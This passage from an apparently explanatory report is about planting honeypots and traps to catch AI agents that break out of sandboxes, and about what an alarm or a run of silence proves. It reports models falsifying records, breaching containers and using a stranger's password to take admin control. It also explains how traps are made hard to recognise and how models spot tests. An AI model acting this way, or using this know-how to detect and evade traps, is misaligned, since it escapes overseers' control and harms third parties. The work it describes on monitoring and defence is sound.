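| Records that exceed a permitted limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

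The third test looks like a success because the model almost completely stopped falsifying the records and writing about graders. It may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or just not to write down its reasoning about graders. The researchers are still trying to find out which.

Some evidence also suggests that training teaches models more than how to spot traps. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. OpenAI compared tests with real work and found that models that scored better in the test also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. Neither result concerns training a model on the traps that had caught it, and no published experiment seems to have tested the effect of such training directly for containers.

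A developer could run such an experiment by dividing its traps into two groups that differ in more than names and passwords. It would train the model on cases from one group and use the other only for measurement. If misconduct fell sharply in the first group but hardly at all in the second, the model would probably have learned to recognise the first kind of trap. The developer has to keep the second group out of training permanently, because even one round would spoil it as a check.

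The same risk applies to the tests developers built after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic says it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its earlier audits. Its simulations of the incidents will be useful for comparing models as long as nobody trains a model to pass them.

### Making traps harder to spot

The most direct response is to make traps more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has based test scenarios on real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure. These methods remove many of the clues found in invented settings.

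Tests built from real conversations seldom contain a way out of a container. If a tester adds one, that part of the test is artificial, even though everything around it is real. Agents also need replies from their tools, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated replies can reveal a test based on real work. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its measurements show.

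Engineers who find a real hole in a nested sandbox's inner container could leave it in place and attach a sensor instead of building a fake one. The agent would find no sign of fakery in the hole itself, because the hole is real. The area beyond the hole matters less, since the alarm goes off as the agent crosses. Similarly, a planted key can open a real account that contains nothing of value, so checking whether the key works wouldn't expose the trap.

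Leaving a flaw open on purpose makes the trap much harder to recognise, but the method depends entirely on the outer barrier. The breakouts at OpenAI showed that agents can find flaws nobody knew about, so leaving a known one open removes a layer of protection. This makes sense in a test environment with no route to anything valuable, but much less in a container where an agent does real work with real data.

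Developers can hide the details of their traps more easily than the fact that they use them. Models will learn from public sources that developers plant traps, and this may help, because traps deter an AI only if it expects them. In the discussion of *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a participant added that decoys of varying quality would leave an AI unsure what the best ones looked like. Developers should keep the locations, names and appearance of particular traps out of public text and any storage that agents can read.

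If developers keep a trap's design secret, outside researchers can't check it. They could share the details with researchers privately, but each extra copy makes the design more likely to end up in training data.

Rotating the bait, so that each run has new keys, hostnames and file names in new places, makes a note from an earlier run of little use. But an agent that has learned that unused cloud keys in backup files are usually fake will recognise the next one whatever its name is, so the kinds of bait have to change as well.

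*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes planning decoys from a service's own source code and luring attackers into an isolated copy of the service. Such decoys should have fewer of the features common to ready-made honeypots. The paper also cites AgentSnare, which leads attacking agents to a simulated host. Its developers reported that no agent exploited the real target in three attempts at each of 15 tasks. Both approaches are meant for outside attackers, who may know the service less well than an agent that works on it every day.

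OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors that change the task and the environment, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These audits have revealed models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. An AI auditor can produce far more variety than a fixed set of scenarios, though its tests may share patterns that a model could learn to recognise.

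A builder could test the disguise before using it by adapting AISI's comparison of transcripts. The builder would show several models pairs of openings, one real and one planted, along with the best available advice on telling them apart, and improve the trap until the models can't pick out the planted opening in most pairs. The trap would then be ready for agents based on those models, but the builder should repeat the test when a more capable model arrives.

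## What can be concluded when a trap fires, or when none does?

When a trap fires, the likelihood that an agent has deliberately crossed a boundary depends on both how good the trap is and how common such breaches are.

### How much an alarm proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a deliberate breach, and that the trap goes off in 90 per cent of those runs and in 1 per cent of ordinary ones. (These figures are invented.) In 100,000 runs there will be 100 breaches, of which the trap catches 90. It will also go off in about 999 of the 99,900 ordinary runs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so an alarm means a breach about 8 per cent of the time:

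P(breach | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

If the builder moves the bait to a place that only 0.01 per cent of ordinary runs touch, false alarms fall from 999 to about ten, and the share of alarms that are real breaches rises to 90 per cent. The trap catches no more breaches than before, but the operator can now take each alarm seriously.

An alarm from the same trap is weaker evidence of a breach when breaches are rarer. Anthropic's search of its old test records gives a rough real-world rate of six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). The table applies the two invented false-alarm rates to that breach rate and to three others.

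| Runs with a breach | Chance an alarm is real, if 1% of ordinary runs set off the trap | Chance an alarm is real, if 0.01% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 23,500 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 8% |

The six runs are an imperfect guide, because the search may have missed some and a mistake by humans had left the connections open. But they suggest that even a well-placed trap could produce more false alarms than real ones. According to TechTarget's *How honey tokens support cyber deception strategies*, contact with a honeytoken means an attack is "almost certainly in progress". That may be true on a company network where only an intruder would go near the bait, but it is less safe to assume when thousands of agents have permission to search files all day.

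A second alarm adds strong evidence of a breach if it is independent of the first. If one run in 1,000 involves a breach, the chance of a breach is 8 per cent after one of the poorer traps fires and 89 per cent after two fire independently in the same run. Two decoy files in the same folder aren't independent, since a single search could open both. A decoy file and a decoy login on another machine are closer to independent.

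### Why a harmless agent takes the bait

Agents often set off traps through ordinary diligence. An agent that gets an unexplained error may list the nearby folders, read the settings and check which other machines respond, as a good engineer would. Instructions to be thorough encourage this, and in Siren, when the recent models looked outside the sandbox, it usually led to no misuse. Agents in security exercises are even harder to judge, because they are assigned to probe whatever they find.

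Using a fake key is much stronger evidence of a breach than reading it. Suppose agents read the key in 95 per cent of breaches and 5 per cent of ordinary runs, but use it in 60 per cent of breaches and 0.01 per cent of ordinary runs. If one run in 1,000 is a breach, about 2 per cent of the runs in which an agent reads the key would be breaches, compared with about 86 per cent of those in which an agent uses it.

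GitGuardian goes further in its Help Net Security showcase, claiming that the use of a honeytoken "is not evidence of an intrusion; it is the intrusion". The same article gives reason to doubt this, because it describes malware, Shai-Hulud, that ran a secret scanner over the whole disk and tested every credential it found. An agent asked to check a project for leaked passwords might properly run a scanner that does the same, which would set off the alarm even though the agent never chose to use that key.

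An alarm can correctly detect deliberate misuse without showing what led to it. In the January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible by giving the target machine a duplicate network address. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model then tried to exit the task eight times but couldn't. It looked for other ways to finish, found a stranger's machine, and used a password from a file there to become its administrator. If that password had been a honeytoken, the alarm would have been correct, because the model had no right to use it. But the operator would have had to read the log to learn that the model had first tried eight times to stop.

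Sometimes an alarm mainly reveals a fault in the container. In the July incidents, the fault came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios. An alarm from a decoy on the public internet would have looked the same if the models had broken out. Either way, the operator would have had to close the connection at once and could have worked out later how far the model was responsible.

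### What silence rules out

No number of runs without an alarm can prove that a model never triggers the trap, but they can put an upper limit on how often it does. If the model triggers the trap in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no alarm in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without an alarm, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is therefore about 1 per cent, meaning that if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no alarm in all 300 runs would have been less than 5 per cent.

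Only runs in which the trap could have gone off count towards *n*. If one run in ten brings the agent near the bait, 300 runs provide 30 useful observations and a bound of about 10 per cent. Runs in which the decoy is missing don't count. GitGuardian argues in its showcase that a decoy that disappears unnoticed after three months is worse than no decoy, because the security team still believes it has protection. The company's software now reports which machines have a decoy and replaces deleted ones.

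*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a useful check. Before each set of runs, the researchers confirmed that the agent could reach its target, could reach its model only through a monitored route, and couldn't reach outside machines. They also confirmed that blocked attempts appeared in the log.

The bound also gets weaker if the model recognises traps. Suppose it recognises 60 per cent of them and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 120 of the 300 runs show what it does when an opening seems real, and the bound rises to 2.5 per cent. Getting back to 1 per cent would take 750 runs. If the model recognises every trap, the absence of alerts is no evidence of what it would do with a real opening.

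When no trap fires, how far the operator should change her mind depends on how many of the traps the model recognised. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the model would take a real way out in 1 per cent of runs, and a 90 per cent chance that it never would. After 300 runs in which no trap fires, the 10 per cent should fall to about 0.5 per cent if the model recognised none of the traps, but only to about 3 per cent if it recognised 60 per cent of them. If it recognised them all, the figure should stay at 10 per cent, however many more runs she adds.

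Recognising a trap doesn't always lead an agent to avoid it. In an interview with Kantrowitz, *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, Snehal Antani, head of the security firm Horizon3, says that in his company's research, AI attackers remarked that something looked like a decoy about 90 per cent of the time, yet clicked on decoys 92 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for expert humans. Horizon3 sponsored the interview, and attacking agents have less reason to hold back than agents doing office work. Still, if a model often takes bait that it has identified, an operator who discards every recognised trap is being too pessimistic. But she would have to test her own model to know whether it does this, and a model with a reason to hide its intentions would be the least likely to.

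### Why 300 runs may be worth ten

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. Runs of a single model rarely are, because its copies tend to recognise or miss the same traps. The runs may also share instructions, tools and a container design.

Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 30 times. If the model always acts the same way in a given scenario, the operator has only ten observations, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. (The shortcut 3/*n* would give 30 per cent, since it is less accurate for small numbers.)

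Most cases lie in between. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats of each scenario and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical behaviour. With 30 repeats and a ρ of 0.5, 300 runs count as about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 15 per cent. Repeating the same ten scenarios another thousand times would barely lower the bound. The operator would learn more from new scenarios with different tasks, openings and bait.

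Even a varied set of tests may omit the situation that matters. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned as an experiment. In simulations, it was more willing than production models to escape sandboxes and get around safety controls, yet it could look largely normal on broad safety tests. An operator who had seen only the broad tests would have had a long run without alarms and felt falsely secure. The bound applies to situations like the ones tested, and the operator has to argue separately that real work resembles them.

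### Pause first, then investigate

An operator doesn't need to be sure of a breach before stopping a run. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *B* is the harm from letting a breach continue and *H* is the cost of a needless halt, then halting is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

For the poorer trap, whose alarms are real only 8 per cent of the time, pausing is justified if a breach would do more than about 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary halt. Freezing one run for ten minutes does very little harm, so an automatic pause makes sense even when most alarms are false. The case for pausing grows stronger as agents gain more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

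Blocking the suspicious action and letting the agent carry on is riskier. Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents warns that an agent may try another route after being blocked, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic tried to make Claude break the rules"). If the agent has already tried a planted key, the next route may have no trap.

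Inference hooks can automatically pause an agent before its next step. Claude waits until the customer's own server replies "allow" or "deny", according to Anthropic's support pages. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) presents them mainly as a way to stop employees from leaking confidential data, but a server that can recognise a customer's card number can also recognise a honeytoken.

Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as retraining the model, withdrawing it or accusing a contractor, need better evidence than a pause does. A human should make them after reading the log.

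### Alarm fatigue

If reading the logs for each alarm takes 20 minutes, the 1,089 alarms from the poorer trap would take 363 hours to review, and the 100 from the better trap would take about 33. The person reviewing the poorer trap's alarms would also find that 11 out of 12 were false, and might start closing them after a glance.

Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable such tripwires. Anthropic has seen something similar with permission requests. According to Exame, the company admits that constant requests tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve, which is one reason it prefers to give agents freedom inside a fixed boundary. TechTarget says honeytokens tend not to add to security teams' alert fatigue because they produce few false alarms. That claim comes from ordinary company networks, and it would not hold in a container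 where the agents' normal work keeps touching the bait.

A noisy trap needs a better location, because muting it also hides the real alarms. Pausing runs automatically reduces the danger from a tired reviewer, because she can leave a run paused until she has time to look at it. But if hundreds of paused runs pile up, her colleagues will press her to release them in bulk.

Babcock and colleagues also suggest outside supervision, which developers would test with "appropriately varied drills". An operator could touch the bait herself, unannounced, then measure how long people take to respond and check whether they stop the right run. Drills are useful because a reviewer might go years without seeing a real breach. They have to vary, or the reviewer will learn to recognise them, much as a model learns to recognise tests.

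A low number of alarms doesn't guarantee a good response. OpenAI's staff let the 27 June run continue even though they knew the alarm was genuine.

### Keeping the evidence

The operator should keep the full log somewhere the agent can't reach. Anthropic lists real-time archiving of transcripts among the common uses of inference hooks, so the server that detects a honeytoken can also store the transcript leading up to that point. The operator should also save the exact version of the model, its instructions and a copy of the container, because a later version may behave differently.

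With these she can replay the run from just before the alarm. If the model uses the key in 18 of 20 replays, it does so regularly from that point. If it uses the key in none of them, the original event may have been a rare accident, though 20 clean replays are still compatible with a rate of up to 14 per cent.

She can also question the model, as Anthropic did after the January incident. SC Media reports that Opus 4.6 said the stranger's machine was a target built for the exercise in 79 per cent of its answers, and a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21 per cent. It never said the machine probably belonged to an outsider. The written reasoning from the original run is consistent with this, since the model considered that possibility in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks. The agreement is useful, but both sources are the model's own words, and Anthropic has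 already had to withdraw one explanation that relied too heavily on such evidence.

An alarm can also invalidate the run's other results. In its rescored experiments, *Gingerbread House* excludes a run in which the agent tried to contact an outside machine, even though the container blocked the attempt. It also rejects a general alarm for any contact with the public internet, because several tasks shared one network and the alarm couldn't have shown which task was responsible.

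### A model caught once

If one copy of a model steals a password, every other copy might do the same in that situation, whereas one employee's theft gives little reason to suspect the rest of the staff. The catch therefore matters for all the copies, but it is a poor guide to how often they would steal. One theft in 300 independent runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.01 and 1.8 per cent.

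A sensible first step is to limit the damage while investigating. The operator can pause other runs that use the same container design, remove access that the tasks don't need and close the hole. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation before resuming them, and is having unreleased models try to break out of that isolation to find its weaknesses. Retraining on the caught case may teach the model to spot traps, so it should come after the replays, and some traps should be kept out of training to check the model afterwards.

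The seriousness of a case depends on the model's behaviour as well as the damage. Anthropic was less concerned about the January incident than about the other three, partly because the model had first tried repeatedly to stop. Anthropic notes that all four incidents involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with others, and argues that such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A model that had hidden its actions or recruited other copies would warrant a much stronger reaction, such as withdrawing it from all work with real access.

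### Who should hear about it

When an agent stays inside a nested sandbox, the main people who need to know are those who run the container and those who decide whether to release the model. Any other companies that use the same container design should hear quickly about the hole the agent found, because their agents may find it too.

A victim outside the company has the strongest claim to be told. Two of the organisations that Claude had entered hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, so they couldn't have replaced stolen passwords or checked for other damage. Anthropic also notified the organisation affected in January. It published a transcript from the incidents so that others could build on its analysis, and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. Outside review matters because a developer has a commercial interest in deciding that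 an alarm was harmless.

Developers also have a legal reason to be careful, since a company that knew about a break-in and kept quiet would be in a worse position than one that reported it. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint, and must bring charges if an offence seems plausible. That is too sweeping, since prosecutors in the United States, for example, have wide discretion.

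### Does all this deception cost developers the model's trust?

Developers who set traps also have to consider what they tell the model, because they may one day need it to believe them. In *Being honest with AIs*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay, Lukas Finnveden imagines offering to compensate a misaligned AI for revealing its goals, showing its full abilities in a test or helping with safety research. The offer works only if the AI thinks it is genuine. The AI would have good reason to suspect another test, since humans control what it sees and remembers and already test it with many invented situations.

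Suppose the AI believes that 99 in every 100 such offers are staged, and that admitting its misalignment would harm it whether or not the offer is real. The payment would then have to be worth more than 100 times that harm before the AI had any reason to accept. The same doubt that makes an AI hesitate at a real opening would make it refuse a real offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* addresses this problem by proposing rules for when developers should tell AIs the truth.

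Finnveden thinks honeypots do relatively little harm to trust. Developers could tell the AI that some of what it has seen about its situation, its safeguards and its opportunities to misbehave is false, without saying which parts. He no longer counts this as deception, and expects the AI's uncertainty to provide most of the benefit of specific lies. Even without such a notice, fake escape routes are so unlike negotiations that a simple policy could let developers lie about escape routes but not when negotiating with the AI.

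He is more worried about experiments that put models in all sorts of situations to learn how they behave, because one of those situations might be a fake offer. He suggests three remedies. Developers could promise never to stage the kinds of deal they may later want to make. They could choose a string of text, an "honesty string", never lie to a model when it is present, and block outside users from sending it. And they could promise to compensate an AI that harms its own interests by helping them, especially if they had deceived it. To keep that last promise, they would have to save the model and the record of what it saw, which anyone investigating an alarm would want anyway.

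These remedies are proposals, and each has a weakness. A user who can't send the real string could still try to convince the model that another one is genuine. Compensation depends on understanding what an AI wants, if it wants anything. A public promise to be honest about deals would do little to reassure a model that has learned from many other experiences that its developers' statements are often false.

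A general notice seems to do little to weaken a trap in a working container. The standing instructions could include: "Some credentials and services in this environment may be decoys. Do not use any that your task doesn't require." This contains no specific lie, and the Tularosa red-teamers did no better against decoys after a similar warning. The notice would do more harm in a staged temptation, because it would encourage the model to suspect every opening. Fewer runs would then count towards the bound, so the researchers would have to run many more.

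Specific false statements can also do harm unrelated to deals. A developer who knowingly tells a model in a test that it has no internet access could teach it to dismiss signs of the real internet when a container fails. The instructions in the Claude incidents included this false statement by mistake.
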